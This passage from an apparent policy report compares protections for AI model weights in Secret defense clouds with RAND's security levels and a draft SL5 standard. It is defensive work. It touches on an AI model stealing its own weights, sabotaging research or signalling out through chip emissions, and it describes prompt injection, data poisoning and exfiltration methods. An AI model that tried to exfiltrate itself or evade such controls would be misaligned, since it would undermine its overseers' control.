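A new version of the model goes through the same steps as the first. The provider must give 30 days' notice if the change is likely to affect security. A version that could run programs or open new network connections would probably require notice, while new weights in the same software might not.

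The operators would normally keep the old version until the new one worked reliably, and perhaps longer in case they had to switch back. During that time, the cloud would hold two sets of weights that a thief could steal.

### Deleting the model

DISA's rules for leaving a cloud service are detailed, but they concern the mission owner's data. The mission owner first copies its data out, then destroys the encryption keys and asks the provider to delete what remains. Its duty extends to backups. The provider must delete the data as soon as the mission owner confirms that the transfer worked, and stays responsible for wiping or destroying the disks at the end of their life.

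The same steps would work for model weights if the files had their own encryption key. Staff would also have to shut the model down to clear the unencrypted copies from the chips' memory.

Ownership of a model may be unclear after an office changes it. Under DISA's guide, the department owns the data that its users put into a cloud service or create there, unless the contract provides otherwise. If the analyst's office fine-tuned the model on Secret documents, the new weights would contain both the developer's work and traces of those documents. The office might claim the weights as its data and ask for a copy when it left. To prevent this, the developer would have to address it in the license.

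A security incident can create another copy of the model's weights. DISA requires investigators to preserve evidence from affected machines, including disk images and the contents of memory. Evidence from a server that ran the model could contain some or all of the weights. Only the government may have the decryption keys for evidence from its part of the cloud, so the developer could not delete that copy itself.

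### The responsibility matrix

The table assumes that an integrator sells the department a finished AI application that runs on another company's Secret cloud. Plain text marks duties and practices that DISA, DoD CIO, German or OpenAI describe, and italics mark inferences.

| | Developer | Cloud provider | Integrator | Mission owner | Cybersecurity service provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | *Decides who may have one* | Secures the servers and disks | Secures the application | No duty specific to weights | No duty specific to weights |
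| Encryption keys | *Controls the keys to the weights only if the contract says so* | Keeps its own staff away from customers' keys | Provides encryption that the mission owner can control | Controls the keys to government data | No stated duty |
| Administrator access | *Only for cleared staff, if the contract allows it* | Manages the servers | Manages the application | Manages user accounts | Monitors administrators' actions |
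| Incident detection | *Depends on what others share* | Monitors its infrastructure and reports incidents | Monitors the application and reports incidents | Arranges and funds the service provider's work | Analyzes, categorizes and reports incidents |
| Usage safeguards | Runs its own classifiers, in OpenAI's case | *Hosts the classifiers* | Limits which documents reach the model | Sets rules for using the application | No stated duty |
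| Updates | *Supplies new weights and fixes* | Patches the servers | Patches the application and gives notice of significant changes | Assesses how changes affect its own use | Receives notice of significant changes |
| Destruction | *Can insist on it only through a contract* | Wipes or destroys disks | Deletes the mission owner's data | Destroys the keys to its data | No stated duty |

The service agreement has to turn this general division into specific duties. An office may act as its own cybersecurity service provider, but DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025) then requires it to make sure the agreement spells out that role too.

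The department keeps some work for itself at Impact Level 6. DoD CIO requires a defense organization to monitor users for signs of an insider threat, although a company may do this at lower levels. Companies can still do much of the other work, such as protecting the servers from malware, but the mission owner is responsible for how well they do it.

The DoD CIO also requires every cloud contract to provide for testing by a certified defense red team, which attacks the system as a real adversary would. Such testing goes further than ordinary penetration testing, and would be most useful to a developer if the red team tried to steal the model's weights as well as the government's documents.

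One of DISA's rules for rented infrastructure could help catch a thief. It requires the mission owner to continuously monitor outgoing traffic for unusual activity, according to STIG Viewer (2024), a website that republishes DISA's security settings. DISA wrote the rule mainly to find machines infected with malware, but a transfer of several terabytes would also be unusual. DISA rates failure to follow the rule in the middle of its three severity categories.

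### When one company's service runs on another's

DISA gives the example of company A, whose software runs on company B's infrastructure in company C's data center. The security guide applies to each company's part of the service. If A holds the contract with the department, it is the prime contractor and is responsible for the compliance of the whole arrangement. It must write the department's security requirements into its subcontracts and tell DISA which other cloud services it uses.

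A inherits B's compliance. For example, if B has already shown that its servers are in an approved room, A does not have to show it again. But A also inherits B's failures, so DISA strongly recommends building only on services that have their own provisional authorization. If B's service has none, DISA assesses it as part of A's service, and B does not automatically receive its own authorization.

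Suppose an integrator sells an analyst's office an assistant built on a frontier model and runs it on a very large commercial ("hyperscale") cloud such as Amazon's. The cloud provider may also own the building that houses it. If assessors found a flaw in the cloud's management network, the department could hold the integrator responsible, even though only the cloud provider could fix it.

The AI developer's role in this chain can vary. It might license the weights to the integrator, which would install them on servers it rents and could probably read them. Alternatively, the cloud provider might host the model and let the integrator send it prompts. That would be safer for the developer because the integrator's staff would not need access to the weights. It is not clear which arrangement Palantir and Amazon used for Claude.

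The mission owner has a larger role if it rents the servers itself and hires an integrator to install the model on them. DISA then treats the integrator as acting for the mission owner, and the integrator's staff must follow the rules for the mission owner's own personnel. DoD CIO's *Cloud Security Playbook Overview* (2024) makes the mission owner responsible for securing any software it hosts and for turning on encryption and logging. A small defense office could therefore be responsible for securing a model file that cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

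Inherited approvals can also lead officials to overlook known risks. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2023) examined five cloud systems and found that none of their authorizing officials had considered the risks listed in the cloud services' own security documents. All five officials believed that the FedRAMP and Defense Department approvals were enough. Five systems are too few to show how common the problem is, but the same mistake could easily happen with an AI application, where the official has to understand services from several companies.

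The cloud provider answers to the integrator, which answers to the department. A developer that joins as a subcontractor must protect the government's information, but that does not require the other companies to protect the developer's weights. The developer has to get the integrator to promise that protection and to obtain the same promise from the cloud provider.

### What OpenAI's terms allow it to do

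Developers can also negotiate contracts that give them a role after installation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the terms the company obtained in its February deal for classified networks and quotes part of the contract.

OpenAI's models may run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field such as those on a vehicle or a drone. OpenAI wanted this limit to keep its models out of autonomous weapons. The limit should also make the models' weights safer, because an enemy could capture an edge device and try to copy the weights from it.

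OpenAI also keeps full control of its safety stack, the safeguards that run with the model. These include classifiers that OpenAI can run and update, and it says they will let it independently verify that the department is respecting its limits on use. Cleared OpenAI engineers are to work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are also to be involved. Defense intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

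OpenAI says other AI labs have relied mainly on usage policies in their national security work. It argues that its own contract provides more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. OpenAI is comparing itself with competitors, and it has not published the whole contract.

Independent verification is also harder in a closed cloud than on OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI must send updated classifiers in through the same controlled route as the model. Any secret text a classifier flags must stay inside, where only cleared people can read it. OpenAI does not say how many of its staff can see the flagged text or how much of it the government lets them see.

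The published terms cover how the department may use the model, but not who holds the weights, who controls the encryption keys or who must tell OpenAI if someone copies the weights. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Termination would end the department's permission to use the model, but someone inside the classified cloud would still have to delete the weights.

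### No named guardian for the weights

DISA's table of roles and DoD CIO's list of security tasks assign duties for government data and the systems that hold it, but do not mention AI developers or model weights. OpenAI's published terms do not assign responsibility for protecting the weights either, though unpublished contracts may do so. A mission owner that hosts the model itself comes closest to having this responsibility, because it must secure the software on its servers. When an integrator sells a finished application, the duty to secure the software falls mainly on the integrator.

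The weights get some protection from being on the same machines as the documents. DISA's definition of a breach includes an unauthorized person gaining access, for an unauthorized purpose, to a system that holds government data. A foreign spy who broke into the server to copy the weights would therefore cause a reportable breach even without opening a Secret document. The cloud provider would have to make a first report within one hour of its security team deciding that the incident was reportable.

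If an administrator who already had permission to use the server copied the weights but left the documents alone, it is less clear that DISA's definition would apply. Taking the copy out of the building would probably break other rules, but the people watching for leaks of Secret documents might not be looking for a copied weight file.

The developer might not hear about either theft. At Impact Level 6, the provider reports incidents to the defense organization that protects the mission owner's system, using SIPRNet email or a secure phone or fax. But DISA requires the provider's incident plan to state how and when the provider will notify other affected parties. A developer could ask to be named in that plan, with a cleared employee to receive the message.

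Every installation also gives the developer more copies of the model to worry about. Suppose a provider runs a model in two regions, each with one stored file, one backup and five groups of chips that each hold a copy in memory. That makes 14 copies, not counting any left over from the transfer or kept from an older version. The copies in memory disappear when the power goes off, but the stored ones remain until someone deletes them.

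## Impact Level 6 compared with the security proposed for model weights

Impact Level 6 does not make anyone responsible for protecting a model's weights. In a 2024 report, RAND examined who might steal the weights, how they might do it and what defenses would stop them. A group of security specialists has since begun to turn RAND's highest security level into a standard that an AI company could build to. Comparing that standard with Impact Level 6 shows which of the standard's defenses a Secret cloud already has.

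### RAND's five levels

RAND lists 38 attack methods, which it calls attack vectors, in nine groups that range from running unauthorized code to recruiting employees. RAND included a method if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The experts then estimated how likely each of five classes of attacker would be to succeed with each method in one operation against an average technology company.

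Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker. RAND assigned most defenses to the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the method being defended against, so defenses against attacks that only states can carry out first appear at SL4 or SL5. Each level also includes the defenses of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
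|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access logs, multifactor login | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside penetration tests | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorized staff | Two |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights in use | Four |
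| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | Eight |

Each government standard is only one item in these lists. SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP High, the baseline that Impact Level 6 builds on, and SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for top-secret compartmented information. RAND therefore did not consider even top-secret protection sufficient by itself against the strongest attackers. It concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

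The upper levels are based on judgments that RAND's experts disputed. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later built a similar scale for research know-how, with 44 attack methods, since a spy can pick up a valuable idea in a short conversation.

AI companies do not publish their security levels. *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights published by the research organization FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This estimate is informal and may be out of date.

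### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, says about 100 specialists from AI labs, government and data center companies contributed to its technical work (SL5 Task Force, 2026). It wants AI labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the group's draft standard in March 2026. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and leaves most ordinary security controls for later. The web edition has 43 controls. Like DISA's baselines, the draft builds on the NIST catalogue.

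The draft assumes the strongest attacker RAND describes, a state operation with a thousand experts and up to $1 billion. The draft's main use case is a lab close to automating its own AI research. Such a lab would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could more easily keep the model off the internet.

The protected assets include "covered models" (those that pass a capability threshold the lab sets), the lab's research, the data that goes into its models and the answers that come out. An attacker could use the incoming data to plant a backdoor, or use the answers to train a copy. The threat model also includes an AI model that tries to steal its own weights or sabotage research, but version 0.1 has no measures specifically for that threat.

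### A closed network with enclaves inside it

The draft divides a lab's computers into two kinds of zone. The larger one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. It can cover several data centers and offices, which communicate over encrypted links. It contains smaller zones called Weight Enclaves, each in a single building, which hold every system that needs direct access to a covered model's weights. Training, fine-tuning, answering prompts and research into the model's inner workings all happen in these enclaves.

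A researcher in an office on the SL5 Network could send a prompt to the model and get an answer, but could not open the weight file. A spy who took over the researcher's computer would face the same restriction.

Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. The lab sets the limit low enough that copying a whole model would take too long to be practical, even if nobody noticed the attempt. This works only if the weights are much larger than the model's answers and other data that must leave. The draft does not suggest a specific limit. Some of RAND's experts had already called the idea very useful, while others had called it both ineffective and harmful to normal work.

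Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted disks, which makes it hard to train one model across several sites.

The links between buildings are another weak point. Each needs at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that even this would protect the traffic from a state over long distances. A Secret cloud has an advantage because government contractors can use devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard, while a private lab may need the government's cooperation to get them.

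### Signed code and two-person authorization

An enclave runs only software that the lab has tested, approved and cryptographically signed. The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclave. In an interactive environment, a researcher types a line of code and runs it immediately, so someone with a stolen login could type a command that copies the weights.

Less restricted work takes place in the rest of the SL5 Network. A covered model can write and run its own experiments there without full human review of the code, but only in confined machines with few privileges.

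The most sensitive operations on the weights or their encryption keys need approval from two people, at least one of them from the lab's highest vetting tier. The lab can enforce joint approval by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. This would stop a single bribed administrator but not two working together.

Impact Level 6 already includes a two-person authorization control that Impact Levels 4 and 5 lack, according to *DoD SRG vRev 5*, myctrl.tools' third-party list of the department's controls. However, the NIST catalogue leaves a blank for the commands that need two people. A cloud provider could therefore require two people to change its security logs but let one administrator copy a weight file, unless the department's own settings ruled that out.

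### Protecting weights in a chip's memory

In an ordinary server, the main processor and its software (the host) manage the AI chips (accelerators). Whoever controls the host may be able to read the weights in the accelerators' memory, even if the weights are encrypted in storage.

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data while a machine is processing it. In the version that Thiergart and colleagues want for accelerators, the process would work like this:

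1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each accelerator, where the host cannot read it.
2. When the accelerator starts, it records which firmware it has loaded and signs the record.
3. The owner of the weights checks the signed record before sending anything, a step called attestation.
4. The accelerator blocks the host from part of its memory and decrypts the weights there.
5. Accelerators working on the same model verify one another and encrypt the data they exchange.
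6. The accelerator encrypts its results before it gives the host access to them.

With this protection, an attacker who took over the host, for example through a hypervisor flaw, should find only encrypted data. A developer could also check the chips in someone else's data center before trusting them with its weights. In a Secret cloud, the developer would probably need cleared staff inside to check them.

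Commercial chips do not yet do all of this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the protection depends partly on a secure area in the host's main processor, so a flaw there could expose the accelerator too. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial chipmakers do not promise protection against physical attacks. The draft therefore calls for tamper protection around the computing cores and memory, where the weights sit unencrypted. This protection might include erasing the data if someone opens the chip.

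An attacker who controlled the host could also misuse signed code by running approved operations in an order that sent out the weights. The draft calls this a composition attack. For example, one operation might copy numbers between parts of memory, and another might return a block of memory as output.

As a defense, the accelerator's firmware could accept only approved sequences of operations. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does this and also removes the owner's need to trust the main processor. Alternatively, the lab could combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that they leak nothing, alone or together. That would not require the chip maker's help, but it would make the software harder to write. It is unclear whether either approach would work for training, or for research in which the operations keep changing.

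RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not ready for production. Participants in the study by Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth in importance among AI security priorities in 2026, and ranked a related idea, a tamper-proof hardware module for holding weights, eighth. Chip makers need years to add such features, so labs have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed.

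### Buildings and vetting

The draft bases its building rules on ICD 705, but a lab would apply only part of that directive. How much the lab applies depends on whether it wants to prevent only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research.

Some of the draft's rules are stricter than the standard ones for intelligence facilities. The standard rules require protected conduits only for cables that carry unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires them for all enclave traffic that leaves the secure area. The draft also requires a pair of interlocking doors at every entrance so that nobody can follow an authorized person in.

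Racks that process covered models need their own shielding, which must reduce the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion over a wide range of frequencies. The shielding is meant to stop eavesdroppers and to prevent an advanced model from sending out messages by varying the chips' electrical activity. The full specification may be more than a lab needs, and Thiergart and colleagues ask for advice on whether a weaker one would be enough.

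The lab would vet its staff in five tiers, according to their access to models and critical systems. Everyone would fill in a private version of the government's background questionnaire, and the lab would also interview staff in the top two tiers and their references. It would rescreen staff every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. Staff in the third tier would have to report foreign contacts, and those in the fourth would also have to report their travel.

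Only people in the fifth tier could enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorized people would have to be present at all times. These rules could stop a thief whom the vetting had missed, but they would be expensive because the lab would need enough top-tier people to cover every shift and escort every repair crew.

Private vetting can use only the records that a company may lawfully obtain. The web edition of the standard, updated in June 2026, now offers an alternative. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* lists a partnership in which the government investigates the staff as the first option and the private tiers as the second. The partnership gives more assurance but may need new legal authority.

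### Checking chips and data from outside

For hardware, the draft mostly follows NIST guidance on supply chains. The lab keeps an inventory of its suppliers, uses more than one where it can, and passes its security requirements on to subcontractors. It inspects critical parts for tampering, for example with X-rays. Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, it tests a sample to confirm that they block the host from protected memory and reject unsigned firmware.

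The draft treats data as another supply that an enemy could tamper with. A spy might hide instructions in a web page that later became training data, causing the model to misbehave in some situations. All outside data would first go to a separate staging area for automated screening, and people would review at least a sample of anything the software flagged. Thiergart and colleagues concede that current screening cannot reliably catch a skilled attacker. Isolation protects the lab while it examines the data, but not from a poisoned file that passes the screening.

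### Row by row

The table compares a Secret cloud that follows DISA's Impact Level 6 rules with the SL5 draft. "Met" means the cloud provides roughly what the draft specifies, "partly met" means it provides some of it, and "absent" means the Impact Level 6 rules have no equivalent requirement.

| | Impact Level 6 | SL5 draft | At Impact Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Government information up to Secret | Covered models, research, inputs and outputs | Partly met: protects classified inputs and outputs, and the weights only incidentally |
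| Assumed attacker | None specified | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | Absent |
| Network | Closed part of SIPRNet, with government users outside the cloud | No outside connections, with weights in separate enclaves | Partly met: isolated from the internet, but no enclaves |
| Building | Secure room approved for open storage | ICD 705 construction, signal protection and shielded racks | Partly met: controlled room, but a less demanding standard |
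| Staff | US citizens with government investigations and clearances | Five tiers of vetting, and two people for weight operations and in secure areas | Partly met: stronger investigations, but no two-person rule specific to weights |
| Code execution | Federal controls on software and startup | Only signed code in enclaves, and no interactive coding | Partly met: general controls, but no ban on interactive coding |
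| Accelerators | Encryption of stored data | Protected memory, encrypted links, attestation and tamper protection | Absent |
| Outbound data | Approval and monitoring of transfers to lower levels | Hardware limit on the rate at which data leaves an enclave | Partly met: controls on transfers, but no cap based on model size |
| Supply chain | Plan approved by DISA | Inspection, supplier checks, chip tests and data screening | Partly met: hardware and software, but not poisoned training data |
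| Assessor | Outside firm, DISA and the mission owner's official | The lab's own security chief or site manager accredits the building | Met, with more independence |

The lack of an assumed attacker also affects the other rows, because people who expect a billion-dollar operation will fill in the blanks in the controls differently from people with no particular attacker in mind.

The most serious gap for weight theft is in the accelerator row, because it exposes the weights in a running machine to the provider's own administrators. Nothing else in the table fully makes up for this, although the network and the guards make it harder to get a copy out of the building.

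A top-secret region would do better in the building row because its rooms must already meet ICD 705, but the public rules for top-secret clouds do not show that it would do better in the accelerator row.

Impact Level 6 is stronger than draft version 0.1 in two areas. Its staff go through government investigations, which a private lab can't conduct, and people outside the company judge whether its controls are good enough. A lab that followed only the draft would protect its chips better than a Secret cloud does, but its claims would get a weaker outside review.

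### "Will build on IL6"

Thiergart and colleagues write that the complete version of their standard "will build on IL6" and that later revisions will map one to the other. The June 2026 update is still version 0.1, and in it they still describe the mapping as a future step. The marks in the table are therefore inferences from the two sets of rules, and the official mapping may differ.

*SL5 Control Catalog*, an unfinished online tool with some placeholder entries, shows how the mapping might look. It starts from the Impact Level 6 controls, changes some of the selections and adds new controls. Labs could also choose extra sets of controls for particular concerns, such as an untrusted construction firm or an AI model that acts as an insider.

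Other government work on AI security starts from a lower baseline. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) provisionally assumes that organizations using its new AI controls already meet the catalogue's moderate baseline. The Defense Department's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* helps system owners adapt security controls to AI. A mission owner could perhaps use it to add protection for model weights to a Secret system without waiting for the SL5 mapping.

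According to MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, the task force leader's team is also building prototypes of mock SL5 data centers with frontier labs. The prototypes could show whether the rules work in practice, which is hard to judge from a list of controls.

### Passing the checks and still losing the weights

A lab could meet every requirement on a list and still lose its weights through a weakness the list didn't cover. RAND warns that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that a rigid list can distract a security team from its own problems. RAND also notes that US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security.

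The draft's best answer is its use of physical limits. A cap on outgoing data slows a thief even if the paperwork is wrong, and it keeps working if the monitoring fails. The draft also requires labs to test whether data can get out. RAND's SL4 list similarly calls for staff to try repeatedly to steal the weights. Such tests give more direct evidence of security than inspecting paperwork does.

However, the draft lets the lab decide how often to run these tests and does not specify how skilled the testers should be. Impact Level 6's penetration tests have the same weakness. The objection therefore applies less to the hardware limits than to the rest of the draft, where a lab could satisfy the wording with a weak version of a control.

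### The labs' part in writing the rules

The companies that would have to follow the standard helped write it. The acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and people from companies that sell security or data center services. A former cybersecurity director of the NSA also contributed. Thiergart and colleagues note that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

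Security engineers at the labs know how researchers use the weights, and a standard written without the engineers' input might be impossible to follow. The draft would also be difficult for the labs to meet, because it would take their best models off the internet, ban a common way of working and require features that current chips lack.

The greater concern is how much the draft leaves to each lab. The lab decides which models count as covered, sets the limit on outgoing data and has its own security chief accredit the building. A company under commercial pressure could make a lenient choice each time and still say it followed the standard. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

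An outside assessor would help, and companies can work with one, as they do for Impact Level 6. Participants in the study by Gekker and colleagues ranked improved auditing protocols for AI companies seventh in importance. Some of the study's co-authors work for an organization that sells this service. A government program could also set the requirements. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort covering hardware, software, staff and facilities. The effort would also protect AI systems from sabotage.

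### The cost to research

Researchers often decide what to run next only after seeing the last result. In a Weight Enclave, they would have to get each new piece of code tested and signed before trying it on the model. This would be especially hard on people who study a model's inner workings, because their research usually needs direct access to the weights. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for this kind of research gives users full access to the weights.

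The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about measures that would reduce productivity or collaboration. Some insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. RAND's SL3 list is a compromise that allows 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limits on output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies.

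The enclaves reduce the burden by applying the strictest rules only to work that accesses the weights. Researchers can test ideas on less sensitive models elsewhere in the SL5 Network and use the covered model through an interface. If AI models come to do most of the research, fewer people will need interactive access, although the models' code will still have to wait for approval when it needs the weights.

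The task force wants labs to prepare the buildings, chips and staff now, and to impose all these restrictions when a model becomes valuable enough. That postpones much of the burden, but it leaves the timing to companies that are competing with one another. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current path, labs will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate their research. A thief would still have any weights stolen before a lab imposed the full restrictions.

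## Why serving a finished model is easier to protect than training one

The SL5 draft would slow researchers down because they keep changing the model and the code around it. An analyst who asks a finished model which units are short of fuel changes neither. In this kind of use, called inference or serving, the computer runs the same weights for every question. Nearly all the public evidence about AI in classified clouds concerns serving, so it shows little about how to protect training.

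### Little sign of training on classified networks

In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarized reporting by MIT Technology Review. Until then, models on classified networks had processed classified documents but had not been trained on them.

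The plan would put a copy of the model and the classified data together in an accredited data center. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a clearance. The Pentagon wanted to practice first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. There is little public evidence that training on classified data has begun.

Classified clouds may get the capacity to train models. Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, with construction to start in 2026. It offers government customers tools for training and customizing models. However, GovCloud handles unclassified work, and the availability of these tools does not mean that any agency has used them on classified data.

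The Pentagon's plan also starts from a finished model. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than training a frontier model from scratch, so an agency could fine-tune a model in a classified cloud without moving a developer's whole research operation there.

Vincent reported that the department moved off Claude within months. That speed also suggests that the models have stayed separate from the data, since the move would probably have taken longer if Claude had been trained on years of military files.

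### What each job needs

The table compares serving a text model with training a frontier model from scratch.

| | Serving | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Separate groups, each holding the whole model | Tens of thousands or more, working as one machine |
| Code | Can stay fixed for long periods | Changes often |
| Staff | Operators, few of whom need to read the weights | Researchers and engineers, many of whom work on the weights directly |
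| Outside data | Users' questions and documents | Huge collections of text, images and code |
| Links between sites | Not needed to answer a question | Very fast, if several sites train one model |
| Output | Mostly text | New weights, with many saved copies along the way |

The biggest difference is in how the chips exchange data. In training, each group of chips works through part of the training data and calculates a small adjustment to every weight. The groups combine their adjustments before starting the next step. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), describes networks built to let tens of thousands of chips exchange these adjustments as a single system. Within one rack of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the links can carry 130 terabytes per second, according to VentureBeat. At that speed, a terabyte of weights could cross the rack in less than a hundredth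 of a second.

Classified networks rely heavily on guards and gateways that inspect traffic at a boundary. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found that the connections between training chips have no comparable inspection points, and that ordinary monitoring may be unable to keep up with the traffic. The paper also examined widely used standards, including the NIST catalogue that the impact levels build on, and concluded that they were not designed for training clusters, although many of the controls still apply.

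Serving a model to a large public also takes a lot of computing. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that serving and continuing research seem to account for a growing share of AI computing costs. But an operator can divide the machines that serve a model into small groups that never exchange data and put a barrier around each group, whereas barriers inside a training run would slow the whole run.

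Hardware failures also make training harder to protect. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can halt a training run that takes weeks. Engineers therefore save checkpoints, which record the model's state so that training can resume from there. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. A lab that saved one every six hours for three months and deleted none would have about 360 copies. The early ones would be worth little, but the last few would be nearly as good as the finished model.

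When a group of chips serving a model fails, the operator sends that group's requests to another group and reloads the same model file. The operator can do the same after a suspected break-in, while investigators examine the affected machines. But stopping a training cluster for an investigation wastes expensive computing time, which gives the lab a reason to keep the cluster running.

Malicious data can compromise both training and serving. A spy could poison the training data, or hide instructions in a document that an analyst later gives to a finished model. Those instructions may lead the model to give a bad answer or misuse a tool, but they do not change the weights that everyone else uses.

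Serving is harder to protect in one respect, because a lab can train its model on machines nobody else uses but may serve it from another company's data center. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in which users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators need protection from both groups' code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how confidential computing could protect both the weights and the users' data during serving.

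### Suppliers and spare parts

A classified cloud may contain the same model of chip as a training cluster, and a state could tamper with the chips for either before delivery. But a training cluster needs many more chips, and its parts fail often, so replacements keep arriving and each delivery gives an attacker another opportunity to tamper. Failed parts also have to leave the building, and some may still hold data.

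*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the policy research institute IAPS, draws on 21 experts and rates hardware tampering among the most neglected threats to AI data centers. An attacker might alter a cable or part of the cooling or power system instead of a chip. IAPS considers parts made in China especially risky and recommends that governments find out where data centers depend on them, then move production elsewhere. It warns that parts from other countries may be compromised too.

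A supplier can do harm by delaying or withholding parts, even if it never tampers with them. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report's prediction that China would delay shipments of generators, transformers and other parts as competition over AI intensified, and its warning that China might withhold the parts needed to repair a data center after an attack. These are predictions, but such delays would hurt a large training site more than a few serving racks in an existing building.

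Attackers can also get in through outside software. In December 2022, attackers slipped a malicious component called torchtriton into the supply chain of PyTorch, a popular framework for training models, as Guo and Tomlinson recount. A serving site uses less software and can leave it unchanged after testing, while a research lab that wants the newest tools has to keep checking new code.

Most servers have a separate processor, the baseboard management controller, whose software runs beneath the operating system and lets administrators restart the machine and update its firmware remotely. An attacker who takes over this controller can keep access even after the operating system is reinstalled. Secret clouds have the same weakness, but the Foundation for American Innovation warns that in a training cluster the damage can spread from the management systems to all the machines.

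NIST's draft does not yet give labs a standard to build to. It covers the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, cooling, staff and suppliers to related work. Guo and Tomlinson say AI data center security still lacks established standards.

### RAND's inference data center

RAND's August 2026 proposal takes advantage of how little a serving site has to do. It calls for secure inference data centers, purpose-built to protect trained models at SL5. The design has three main technical elements:

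- Partitioning divides the system into separate "realms", so that a break-in to one does not open the others.
- Data diodes let information pass in one direction only.
- Formally verified protocols govern what the realms can send one another.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design obeys a stated rule, such as that the realm holding the weights can send out only messages of a fixed format and length. A proof covers every message the design allows, while testers can try only a few million. The proof does not cover a rule the engineers forgot to write down or a chip that someone altered at the factory.

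An analyst's question could enter such a site through one diode and the answer could leave through another. Ordinary network software relies on the receiver to confirm each delivery, which a diode prevents, so the site needs special protocols. An attacker who got a malicious command in through the first diode would see no reply on that path, and would also have to defeat the checks on the outgoing side to get data out.

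A few months earlier, in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), RAND's Steve Comer and his colleague William Young described how to arrive at a design of this kind. They began with the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps a data center has to perform, and cut every step and feature it could do without. They then limited what each remaining part could do. The resulting design had fixed software, no networking, few physical deliveries and few people on site. It could also tolerate delays and downtime.

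They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system "has limited upside". Impact Level 6 takes roughly that approach, since it applies stricter rules to a close copy of a commercial cloud, with its wide choice of services and all the software those services need.

RAND concedes that its design's limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A model hosted this way could not browse the web or send an email for its user. Fixed software is also slow to repair. If someone finds a flaw, the operator must either leave it in place or reopen a carefully closed system. Leaving it may be reasonable where an attacker can barely reach the flaw, but would fit poorly with DISA's 30-day deadline for fixing serious weaknesses.

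RAND says proven technology is enough to build such a site today. It also urges interested organizations to start detailed design and prototyping, so the claim is about the available parts and has not been tested on a working site.

### How much a limit on outgoing data helps

IAPS calls model weights "uniquely defensible" because they are so large. The time needed to steal them depends on how fast data can leave the building.

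A model with a trillion weights, each stored as one byte (eight bits), takes up 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy it out over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 13 minutes. Over a link limited to 1 megabit per second, the same theft would take about 93 days. If the thief used only a tenth of the slower link to avoid attention, it would take more than two and a half years.

The 93-day figure needs a safety margin because, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out, a thief can shrink the file first. If compression cut it to a tenth of its size, the transfer would take about nine days. A thief with access to three sites could also take a third of the file from each. The limit also has to cover every way out, including the network that administrators use to manage the machines, because a thief can use any route the lab overlooks.

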